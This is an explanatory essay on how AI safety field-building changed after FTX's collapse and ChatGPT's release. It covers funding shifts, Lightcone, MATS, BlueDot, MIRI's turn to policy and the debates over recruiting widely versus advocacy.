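# How AI safety field-building strategy changed after ChatGPT

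## November 2022 to mid-2023: a funding collapse, then sudden public attention

AI safety field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that more or better AI safety work gets done. "AI safety" covers any effort to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including policy work as well as research. Field-builders write courses, match newcomers with mentors, run fellowships and conferences, give career advice, make grants and rent out desks. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that this work is valuable because one hour of it may enable many hours of research or policy work by other people.

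FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of AI safety field-builders' largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, leaving them short of money. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within six months AI risk had gone from a niche concern to front-page news. Field-builders argued over whether to respond to the attention by growing quickly, moving effort into policy and public advocacy, or staying selective about whom they brought in.

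### Who built the field, and how large it was

Before ChatGPT, most field-building ran through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Student groups recruited on campus. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, taught free online courses. MATS, a research programme that pairs selected newcomers with experienced mentors, began as a part-time project of Stanford students. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran conferences, supported local groups and hosted the EA Forum, where field-builders held much of their public debate.

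EA supplied both the motivation and the funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2026). The usual argument for prioritising AI relied on longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the welfare of future generations. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025), grouped AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community under one longtermist heading. A shock to EA's finances or reputation would therefore harm AI safety too.

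The field was small. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The best estimate from around ChatGPT's release is in Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, which put the total at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton took the geometric mean of three estimates for each type of work. The estimates for technical research were 196, 580 and 267 people, with a mean of about 310, and those for governance and strategy were 151, 100 and 81, with a mean of about 107. The spread among the technical estimates shows roughly how uncertain the total is. Hilton warned that the increase from 80,000 Hours' previous figure of 300 reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

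For 2025, 80,000 Hours relied on a count by Stephen McAleese of about 600 people in technical AI safety work and 500 in non-technical work. These figures are about double Hilton's for technical work and more than four times Hilton's for policy and advocacy. The comparison is rough because McAleese counted staff at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety. His count therefore leaves out academics who do similar work under other names and includes some people who spend only part of their time on AI safety.

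Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026, and the partial figures measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. A commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligent AI, guessed that a few hundred do direct alignment research. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the number at about 373 out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

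The intake has grown faster than any of these totals. According to 80,000 Hours, two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. That is nearly twice the number of people in the whole field a year earlier, although some fellows may attend more than one programme and others will leave.

80,000 Hours credits "some" of this growth to the rise of large language models but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in choosing their path. The survey is decent evidence that the projects reached the people who joined, but it can't show how many would have joined without them, and it leaves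 out everyone who was put off.

### FTX takes the money away

The FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm for longtermist causes, opened in February 2022. By November it had given over $190 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), and it looked set to supply as much as 40% of EA's longtermist grants for the year. Only part of the money went to AI, as the fund also paid for shelters against biological weapons, post-catastrophe infrastructure and CEA. On 10 November its whole team resigned, saying in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

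On the same day, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected FTX grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it, so it would have to turn down a larger share of requests. Karnofsky gave two further reasons for being more selective. Falling markets, particularly the drop in Meta's shares, had shrunk the fortune that funded Open Philanthropy, and the longtermist community's growth meant more applicants.

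To set the new bar, Karnofsky's team ranked nearly all the grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and sorted them into tiers. The team then calculated how much it could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the bar so that the grants above it would fit that budget. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, from January 2023, reports that about 40% of the past longtermist money would have qualified outright, and about 70% when counting grants that now had to meet extra conditions. Karnofsky gave 55% as a point estimate.

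So nearly half of what the field's largest funder had recently paid for would no longer have qualified. Karnofsky still expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, and the pause had ended around the turn of the year, but there was now more competition for each dollar. ChatGPT did not cause this change, since Karnofsky had announced the pause twenty days before ChatGPT's public release.

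FTX failed and ChatGPT launched in the same month, November 2022, so any comparison of the field before and after that month measures the effects of both. A project that shut down in early 2023, or that dropped the EA label, may have been responding to either event.

### Two public statements

AI safety gained public respectability in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs did not stop, but the signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning.

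In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 80,000 Hours describes the signers as hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other notable figures. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing didn't commit them to any particular policy, which presumably made it easier to sign. Student organisers could now start their pitch with the list of signers instead of the argument about future generations they had needed six months earlier.

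### Araujo's three phases

Renan Araujo had spent the previous year on Condor Camp, a project to find talent among Brazilian university students. In June 2023 Araujo posted an account of how conditions for field-building had changed, based on that work and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects. The account, which Araujo called a rough draft, covered low- and middle-income countries with practically no AI safety community. It is still the most useful breakdown of the period written at the time, because it separates three things that changed at different times: money, reputational risk, and the standard a new project had to meet.

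Until November 2022, in what Araujo called the growth phase, funding was easy to get, especially for experiments. Talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, sounded odd, but this mattered little. Standards were correspondingly low. Bright generalists from EA started projects without much background in AI safety, and the projects were useful mainly for showing where talented people were. However, longtermist arguments were poorly received in places with urgent problems of their own, so many organisers, including Araujo, sometimes presented AI safety less prominently, as one of several EA causes.

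The crisis phase ran from November 2022 to March 2023. FTX's money disappeared and other grantmakers became slow and wary, which Araujo thought hurt experimental projects most. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the community added to the damage. Araujo had heard reports from Brazil, India and Mexico of professors warning newcomers that AI safety was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult. The standard rose sharply, and Araujo wrote a memo urging the field to slow its global expansion. Some projects won funding months later, after their people had left because they couldn't afford to wait.

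Araujo dated the mainstream phase from March 2023, when the pause letter came out. Attention to AI had been growing since ChatGPT's release four months earlier, but by this account attention to AI *safety* took off with the letter. Funding was recovering, mainly because Open Philanthropy had resumed grants, but was still lower than in the growth phase. The stigma had faded, and people were willing to consider even the stranger scenarios.

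Araujo wanted to keep the standard about where the crisis had left it, but for new reasons. Many interest groups were now competing for the same officials and professors. Someone whose first meeting with AI safety people was amateurish might quickly turn to another group for good. Araujo was especially uneasy about newcomers who wanted to influence regional policy immediately, with no record of such work.

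Recruits could also end up working on capabilities, making AI systems more powerful. Araujo knew of people who had done so after accepting the arguments about AI risk, emigrating and training on fellowships. At a recent EA conference, at least three people had told Araujo they wanted to build "AI apps". Governments anxious about falling behind might also treat any talk of powerful AI as a reason to speed up. The resulting advice was to train a small group of colleagues, avoid mass advertising, get criticism early from experienced people, and approach senior decision-makers only after that.

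All of this is anecdote, and Araujo was more confident about the description than about the advice. The post also raises the best objection to that advice. Public interest might not last, and whoever spoke first might set the terms of the debate, in which case a high standard would waste the opportunity. Araujo also allowed that the advice might be wrong in the opposite direction, because field-building did more for capabilities than for safety and should stop. One reader replied that it was too late to worry about speeding up capabilities. Araujo agreed that the concern had weakened but did not drop it.

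### The Lightcone Offices close

Some people in Berkeley had reached the more drastic of those conclusions. Lightcone, the team behind the forum LessWrong, had opened a shared office there in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it. Each month the team spent about $70,000 on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, which came to about $1.3 million a year before staff time. On 24 March 2023, as AI safety was becoming respectable, Lightcone closed the office.

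Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, explained the decision to the office's users in January. He had thought the offices were worth running only if the community using them was roughly on track to solve important problems, and he no longer trusted that it was. He could not justify "doing things that pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". FTX had done a lot to change his mind. He thought its conduct was mostly a larger-scale version of habits he saw elsewhere in the community, including a lax attitude to honesty. He also noted that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had helped make AI commercially attractive and start a race between Microsoft and Google.

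He posted that message with an earlier one, from October 2022, in which he had already made most of the same case. He had come to think that talking about AI risk mainly made people excited about AGI and more eager to race towards it. Much alignment research looked to him suspiciously like capabilities research, and much of it seemed aimed at making the subject look legitimate. He wrote that EA was recruiting so aggressively in the Bay Area that it was crowding out the older rationalist community around LessWrong, which he thought was better equipped to reason about the problem. He feared that much current field-building was doing net harm. He also suspected that he was rationalizing a simpler feeling, which was that his social world had become professional and he missed how it used to be.

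Habryka, an insider, wrote down his doubts about indiscriminate growth in October, during the boom and while funding was still available, so neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT can have caused them. FTX's collapse strengthened those doubts and probably determined the timing. ChatGPT may have increased the worry about a commercial race.

It is harder to say whether Habryka was right. His evidence was mostly what he had seen and heard, and nobody can test how the founding of OpenAI would have gone without the people who worried about AI. 80,000 Hours concedes that field-building can send people into harmful work or put off the most capable people, and that some critics think the field has mostly sped AI up. It judges such outcomes much rarer than good ones. That judgement also rests largely on what its own staff have seen, and 80,000 Hours has a stake in the answer because it does field-building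 itself.

Habryka's colleague Ben Pace had a more practical complaint about how newcomers were selected. Those on the MATS programme had used the office for two and a half months at a time, and Pace would rather have met them first at a four-day workshop and then invested in the best few. One person Pace interviewed said they often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was working out how to get rewarded. Lightcone later began running a space again, on different terms. Lighthaven, its Berkeley venue, charges for most things and mainly hosts events and programmes. Ten to twenty people, including Lightcone's own staff, have a permanent place there, whereas the old offices gave more than a hundred people standing access.

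## 2023: grow fast, stay selective, or turn to policy and the public

Lightcone closed its offices because its leaders doubted that a bigger community would be better. Many others drew the opposite conclusion from the same few months. Some organisers wanted to recruit widely while AI was in the news, and MATS wanted to grow while staying selective. A smaller group, including one of the oldest alignment research institutes, decided that training researchers now mattered less than talking to governments and the public.

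The case for growing quickly rested partly on evidence from universities. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a forum post from June 2023 ("CB" is community-building), compared EA groups with AI safety groups at universities that had both. The AI safety groups drew more engagement, including from people with relevant skills. The post overstates this evidence by calling it "experimental data". Students were not randomly assigned to groups, and the comparison covers the year in which ChatGPT raised interest in AI and the FTX scandal hurt EA's reputation. *Let’s set new AI safety actors up for success* adds a more political reason. If the existing community dismissed newcomers because they had once scoffed at the subject or didn't know its vocabulary, the world might move on without that community.

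In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, recalls an influential 2022 memo arguing against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the quality of the field.

### MATS answers three objections

In May 2023, Kidd replied to such critics on behalf of MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. The critics expected fast growth to produce more aspiring researchers than jobs, lead people into capabilities work, and weaken the field's collective judgment by adding naive or overly deferential newcomers. Kidd accepted all three concerns as real and explained what MATS was doing about each.

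Kidd mainly argued that trained people create jobs. Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring, among them Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Kidd expected public interest to bring in more funders and employers, and wanted competent safety researchers at the new organisations early. MATS also ran a four-month extension, because two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising. Kidd counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills for later. That standard is so easy to meet that meeting it is little evidence of the programme's success.

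Better evidence came from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent research may be a choice, or something people do while they wait for a job. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

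The current figures are better: MATS now counts 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. So Kidd's forecast about new organisations was reasonably accurate. But MATS is selective, and the critics were worried about fast growth across the whole field. A selective programme can place most of its graduates while many people who took an introductory course find no work in the field. MATS later heard from employers that hiring had become extremely selective even as the field grew.

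On the concern about capabilities, Kidd thought most scholars would have ended up in AI anyway, because the median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and EA channels. It paid much less than an industry internship, and its application form required serious engagement with questions about AI risk. These barriers probably put off people who only wanted a line on their CV. But for summer 2023 MATS also advertised on Twitter and on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, and expected average applicant quality to fall somewhat as a result.

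Kidd then estimated that one more median MATS scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy problems left. Kidd thought it very unlikely that each cohort would lose one to five people to capabilities, but argued that the rest would more than make up for them if it did.

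### The ratio argument

In 2026, a LessWrong commenter applied this reasoning to invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, the ratio is 10 to 1. If a programme then trains 1,000 more people and half go into each field, a split the commenter considered very pessimistic, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, or 7 to 1. The ratio improves because 500 more people enlarge the safety field by half and the capabilities field by only a twentieth. With these starting numbers, the ratio gets worse only if more than ten recruits join capabilities for each one who joins safety.

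The argument assumes that the ratio matters more than the absolute pace of capabilities work. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and progress towards it is proportional to the number of people working on it. The extra 500 capabilities researchers bring the date forward by almost six months. In the remaining time, the larger safety field does about 14,300 person-years of work, compared with the 10,000 that the smaller field would have done in the full ten years. This is a much better outcome if making AI safe takes a certain quantity of research, but a worse one for anything that takes calendar time however many people work on it, such as negotiating a treaty. Someone who no longer expects technical solutions to arrive in time should therefore care more about the lost six months.

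Counting researchers also treats recruits as interchangeable. Other commenters in the same discussion shared Habryka's worry about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If field-building is to blame for those companies, they outweigh any number of median researchers. One commenter replied that field-building should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Another doubted that everyone counted on the safety side of the ratio belongs there, since some alignment work makes today's models more useful without helping to control much stronger ones.

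To show how few people MATS sends to capabilities, the first commenter quoted its alumni figures, which were the 49% and 29% above plus 1.4% "working/interning on AI capabilities". Leaving out the independent researchers, the commenter calculated that about three people go to capabilities for every hundred who go to safety.

The 1.4% is one person out of 72. MATS first published 7%, or five people, then corrected it because two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the report covered and two others had replied too late for the dataset. Including the two late replies gives three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought that figure misleading because it had left out other late replies. Of those three, MATS lists one on Anthropic's pretraining team, one doing "alignment and pretraining" there, and one at a startup incubator with a safety focus. Models get most of their general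 ability in pretraining, so two of the three were doing work very different from building the image generators in Kidd's exchange rate. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and those who had left for capabilities work may well have been less willing to answer one from their old safety programme.

Someone writing for MATS in the same discussion gave a less favourable figure from its longer-running career data: eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. That is far more leakage than 1.4%, but it still easily passes the ratio test. The same person now thought that one new safety researcher might offset closer to a hundred capabilities researchers. The whole defence depends on how many one safety researcher can offset, which nobody has measured.

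### Can a growing field keep its judgment?

Kidd responded to the worry about deference by listing features of the programme. Scholars owned their projects and saw far more of their peers than of their mentors, and several had switched mentors when their interests changed. A month into the in-person phase, each had to submit a plan explaining which threat they were working on and how their research would reduce it. Seminar speakers disagreed with one another. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentors saw the problem without simply adopting that view. All this is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the approach worked.

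Late in 2025 Kidd and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone argued about whether the quality of MATS participants had fallen. Habryka thought the median participant had become weaker over several cohorts, and said that by the end of a programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected that claim, pointing out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had gone up. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out machine-learning research, and thought this was a good thing.

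Kidd's figures are decent evidence that technical skill rose, but the objection from 2023 was about judgment, which a coding test doesn't measure. One person who took part in both 2023 and 2025 found Habryka's remark "sadly somewhat true" of some 2025 scholars, though most were very concerned about the risk. They remembered more very impressive people in the 2023 cohort, but also more very incompetent ones.

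The underlying disagreement was about whether a field can recruit widely and filter later. Kidd thought that if outreach brought in weak candidates, grantmakers and advanced programmes could turn them down, forums could moderate more strictly, and funders could slow growth as a last resort. Habryka replied that people who feel they belong to a field, when refused resources, push to lower the standard or learn to imitate whatever the evaluators reward. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions. Kidd had felt little such pressure at MATS but allowed that it might come with time. If Habryka is right, the serious mistake is recruiting too widely at the start, before the harm is visible.

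In replies to the 2023 post, Kidd said that how much of this risk is worth taking depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Since summer 2022, MATS had been trying to get as many people as was prudent working on the problem in parallel. Kidd thought slower, more careful research would be better if there was more time, because growing the field rapidly was itself a risk.

### Nineteen experts on sprinting and pacing

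CEA staff Justen, Base and Li surveyed senior AI safety experts about timing in 2023, before the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for EA leaders. They sent the survey to 54 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. Eleven respondents worked on technical questions and eleven on governance, including three who did both. The organisers asked readers to treat the results as the opinions of experts whom experienced CEA employees know well. People hostile to EA were unlikely to be on the list, and respondents answered quickly.

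One survey question was whether the field should sprint, using its resources on a special opportunity in the next year or two, or pace itself. About eight respondents favoured pacing, because they expected to have as much influence for another five to ten years. About five thought the next few months were especially valuable for policy, and either four or five (the published summary gives both numbers) thought the same of the next one to two years for the field as a whole. Those who favoured sprinting mentioned short timelines, the coming UK summit on AI safety, the US election, and the chance to set the terms of the debate. Those who favoured pacing expected other openings for policy and thought the field was too immature to use this one well. With so few answers, the difference between the roughly eight who favoured pacing and the nine or ten who saw a special opportunity is too small to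 be meaningful, and the safest reading is that well-informed people were split.

Respondents agreed more about whom to recruit. They most wanted information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. Many also asked for senior people, including policymakers with technical expertise. They wanted the field to grow by adding specific and mostly scarce kinds of people, whom a campus group would struggle to supply.

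A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. A majority also thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's AI safety work by encouraging clear thinking and sensible priorities. These views are compatible if the problem was EA's reputation, and respondents did mention "cultiness" among the bad associations. They disagreed much more about how far EA should commit itself to AI safety. Asked to assume that AI safety received 30% of EA's money and talent, they proposed shares from about 20% to about 100% for the next year or two. After filling in the survey, Barnes (2023) wrote in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that it was still an open question whether the EA community should grow AI safety further or AI safety should become a separate field.

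### Elmore's case for going public

Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause in AI development, thought all this recruiting served only half of the available strategies. In September 2023, during a week of debate on the EA Forum about a pause, she distinguished an inside game, which seeks influence through private access to officials and companies, from an outside game of public pressure such as protest and campaigning. AI safety had understandably specialised in the inside game, because before ChatGPT the public would have dismissed the subject as science fiction. That had changed by August 2023, when 76% of American adults in one poll worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly with AI.

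Elmore wanted a global, indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it was safe to proceed. Her deeper aim was to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. Public support would give politicians some protection from the industry's lobbyists. It would also give outside evaluators leverage, since a company under public suspicion has a reason to let them in. Delay is usually considered a drawback of regulation, but here it would be the goal. The most relevant part of her case for field-builders was that advocacy needs different skills from research, so it could recruit people whom nobody else was using. Elmore herself had not worked on AI safety until there was a pause to campaign for.

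Elmore's evidence that advocacy works was historical and included women's suffrage, Prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving. These campaigns all won, so they can't show how often campaigning succeeds. She admitted that causation is hard to prove here but argued that with stakes this high even a modest chance was worth taking. The polls are weaker support than they look, because people can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up.

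Many people had told Elmore that protesters would embarrass the insiders, so that companies would stop cooperating and contacts in Washington would become less receptive. From her experience in animal welfare, she thought radical groups made moderate ones more welcome. She answered the complaint that "pause AI" was too vague to be a policy by saying that advocates supply the direction and leave the details to legislators. She took more seriously the danger that training algorithms would keep improving while regulators limited computing power, so that the next large training run might produce a sudden jump in ability. She still expected a pause to gain time on balance, and suggested that regulators could allow controlled increases in computing power.

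Elmore had the least to say about politicisation. If one party's leader adopted the slogan, the other party's voters might turn against it overnight. She called this a real risk, but expected AI to become partisan anyway and recommended a broad coalition. One reader found this cursory and asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the statement on extinction risk if the protests had begun half a year earlier. No one can know, but the question is a good one because those signatures were a gain from the inside game that earlier protests might have prevented. The dispute has continued, with Leicht (2025) arguing in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that he expected a popular movement to do more harm than good, whereas Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) blames the community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

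Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had a different problem with protest. He had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at one of Elmore's protests, outside Meta's San Francisco office, partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), he said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse. Elmore replied that audiences take away something more general than the slogan, such as that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option, so a short message could be unspecific without being false.

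Miles came to accept that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he was still not convinced that *campaigning* for a pause would help, because political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. He also feared that political argument would harm his own thinking, since a person who chooses words to win may end up believing them. He compared working out the truth about a hard question to making semiconductors in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and that rationalists worried too much about contamination. Her own experience partly supports Miles, though. She had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple demand, but people misread it, and some accused her of racism towards foreign companies.

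By the end, Miles had come to suspect that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure by their own standards. He still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody to. Many people share this attitude, which leaves a movement short of volunteers.

### MIRI puts policy first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than Miles and changed its own work. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up AI, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it turned to the alignment problem, and it spent most of the next two decades on research and on building communities to support that research. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that their latest research push had largely failed.

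MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in January 2024. Its top priority became policy, with the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications came second, mainly to support the policy work, and research continued as the third priority. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

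MIRI made this shift after changing its mind about two things. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time. The public's reaction had also pleasantly surprised them. An article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Still, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

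This was a stronger challenge to ordinary field-building than Elmore's, because it came from people who had spent years trying to do the research themselves. If they were right, programmes like MATS were training people for work that would not be finished in time. But MIRI had always been unusually pessimistic, and most of the field did not share its estimate. One MIRI staff member disagreed in the announcement, and thought research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term. For the next one to three years, that person expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation.

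MIRI had recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving alignment. One supporter of the announced change asked whether they could now do policy and outreach, which need quite different skills. A critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

MIRI responded largely by hiring. In the institute's first newsletter since July 2022, Stewart reported that it had a new manager for communications and media and that her team was growing. Stewart, a former maths and programming teacher, had just joined that team. MIRI was also starting a technical AI governance group to work on topics such as safety standards and the weaknesses of companies' voluntary commitments. The group had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of 2024.

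## 2023 to 2024: what BlueDot, MATS and CEA changed

While MIRI was hiring for policy work, the organisations that recruited and trained newcomers had to decide how to respond to the people ChatGPT had made curious about AI risk. BlueDot Impact set out to teach thousands of them. MATS kept rejecting most applicants but changed its selection criteria. CEA appointed a new chief executive, who declined to turn it into an AI safety organisation.

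### BlueDot chooses scale

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. At the start of 2023, its courses were still on a static web page, attendance records were patchy, and moving one student to a different discussion group took a staff member five to ten minutes. Staff automated much of this during the year. According to BlueDot Impact's review of 2023, by the end of the year a team of the same size could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months.

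BlueDot Impact trained 800 people in 2023 and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. In mid-2024 it asked donors for $5 million to use that capacity, and it planned to hire full-time teaching fellows to lead the discussions. Its cost per student fell from £1,200 to £550. This was partly a return to an earlier level, since the January 2022 course had cost £440 per student, according to *2022 AI alignment course*, a forum summary of its results. That course was much more basic, though, with little support for the keenest participants.

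The plan was aimed at "decision-makers" in government and industry. BlueDot argued that governments train their staff badly and pay too little to attract the best people, and that technology companies attract those people but give them reasons to hurry. It planned to teach both groups. The plan combined fast growth with some of the policy camp's aims, but these were hard to reconcile, because few of the 5,000 people taking a free online course in a year can be among "the world's most influential decision-makers". BlueDot gave examples of such students (policymakers, startup chief executives, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic) but didn't say what share they made up.

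BlueDot's 2024 courses lasted twelve weeks. Students spent eight weeks reading and meeting once a week in groups of six to nine, then four weeks on a project of their own. BlueDot made the courses part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already. On the course that began in June 2024, 67% of students attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in March (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*).

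In December 2024 BlueDot tried a five-day course of three hours a day, advertised in *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and its results in maths and coding surprised many experts. BlueDot decided its courses were too narrow for what was coming, interviewed more than 50 people in the field and redesigned the courses. Its *Course portfolio vision*, from 2025, calls for "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". The workforce would include treaty negotiators, chip security experts, biosecurity specialists and economists.

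Most people now start with BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course. As of December 2026, the course page lists the same 25 hours of work over either five days or five weeks, with three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion each day or week. BlueDot tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CVs, only about what they will do next. This audience is very different from the decision-makers of 2024. The one-week format suits it, since somebody preparing to change careers can clear a week more easily than a senior official can.

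BlueDot also does more for students after they finish. In 2024 it introduced the best students to experts and passed their details to employers such as Anthropic. By November 2026, it was running in-person programmes and had awarded $12.6 million in total. It offered up to $20,000 for small projects and between $20,000 and $200,000 for a career change, media work or a new organisation. BlueDot estimated in *Startup studio*, an announcement about recruiting founders, that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and said that the number needed to reach 100,000 by 2030. That would be a fiftyfold increase, much faster growth than the critics of "mass movement building" whom Kidd had answered in 2023 were worried about.

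BlueDot probably fell well short of its plan to train 3,000 people in 2024. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 3,500 people under 2024, which would beat the plan if it counted that year alone. The figure is probably a running total, because another BlueDot post uses the same number for everyone it had trained up to then. If so, BlueDot trained at most 2,200 people in 2024, since it had taught at least 1,300 before the year began. Its later running totals were about 5,000 in 2025, over 7,000 in April 2026 and over 10,000 in November 2026. Some pages carry older figures. One BlueDot summary still gave 5,000 in July 2026, and the AGI Strategy page gives both 10,000 and 12,000.

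The plan's figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 8,800 people. BlueDot grew very quickly, but it seems to have passed that number between April and November 2026, less than a year late.

BlueDot's income was less regular. Open Philanthropy first announced its August 2024 grant as £3,867,018 over two years, or about $4.98 million. *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for such grants, lists $2,468,511 after a change in February 2025, about half the original amount. Neither funder gave a reason, but a loss of confidence is unlikely, because the next grant Good Ventures listed was $25,649,888 over three years. The bigger grant may have replaced the second year of the smaller one. BlueDot's timeline still lists $5 million for 2024.

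### What became of BlueDot's students

BlueDot's appeal to donors relied on one result from a May 2024 follow-up of people who took its AI alignment course in January 2022. The number working on AI safety had risen from 18 (5%) when they started to 123 (37%) two years later.

The increase doesn't measure the course's counterfactual impact, because a before-and-after comparison also attributes to BlueDot changes that would have happened without the course. People apply to an alignment course because they are already considering that kind of work, and some would have gone into it anyway. The timing also helped this class, as ChatGPT came out ten months after the course began and the field then grew. Some participants probably went on to other programmes, which can count the same careers among their own successes.

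To isolate the course's effect, BlueDot would have to know what happened to similar people who did not take it. It accepted 342 of its 450 applicants. The 108 it rejected were presumably weaker on average, so comparing them with the whole class would overstate the course's effect. Comparing only the applicants near the borderline would be fairer, and admitting those applicants at random would be fairer still. There would be plenty of borderline applicants. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* found that assessors had rated 20% of the strongest participants "neutral" when they applied, compared with 25% of all participants. BlueDot concluded that it had probably rejected some good people.

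BlueDot's lack of a comparison is common. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 such programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. The programmes that discuss their counterfactual impact rely on asking participants about it.

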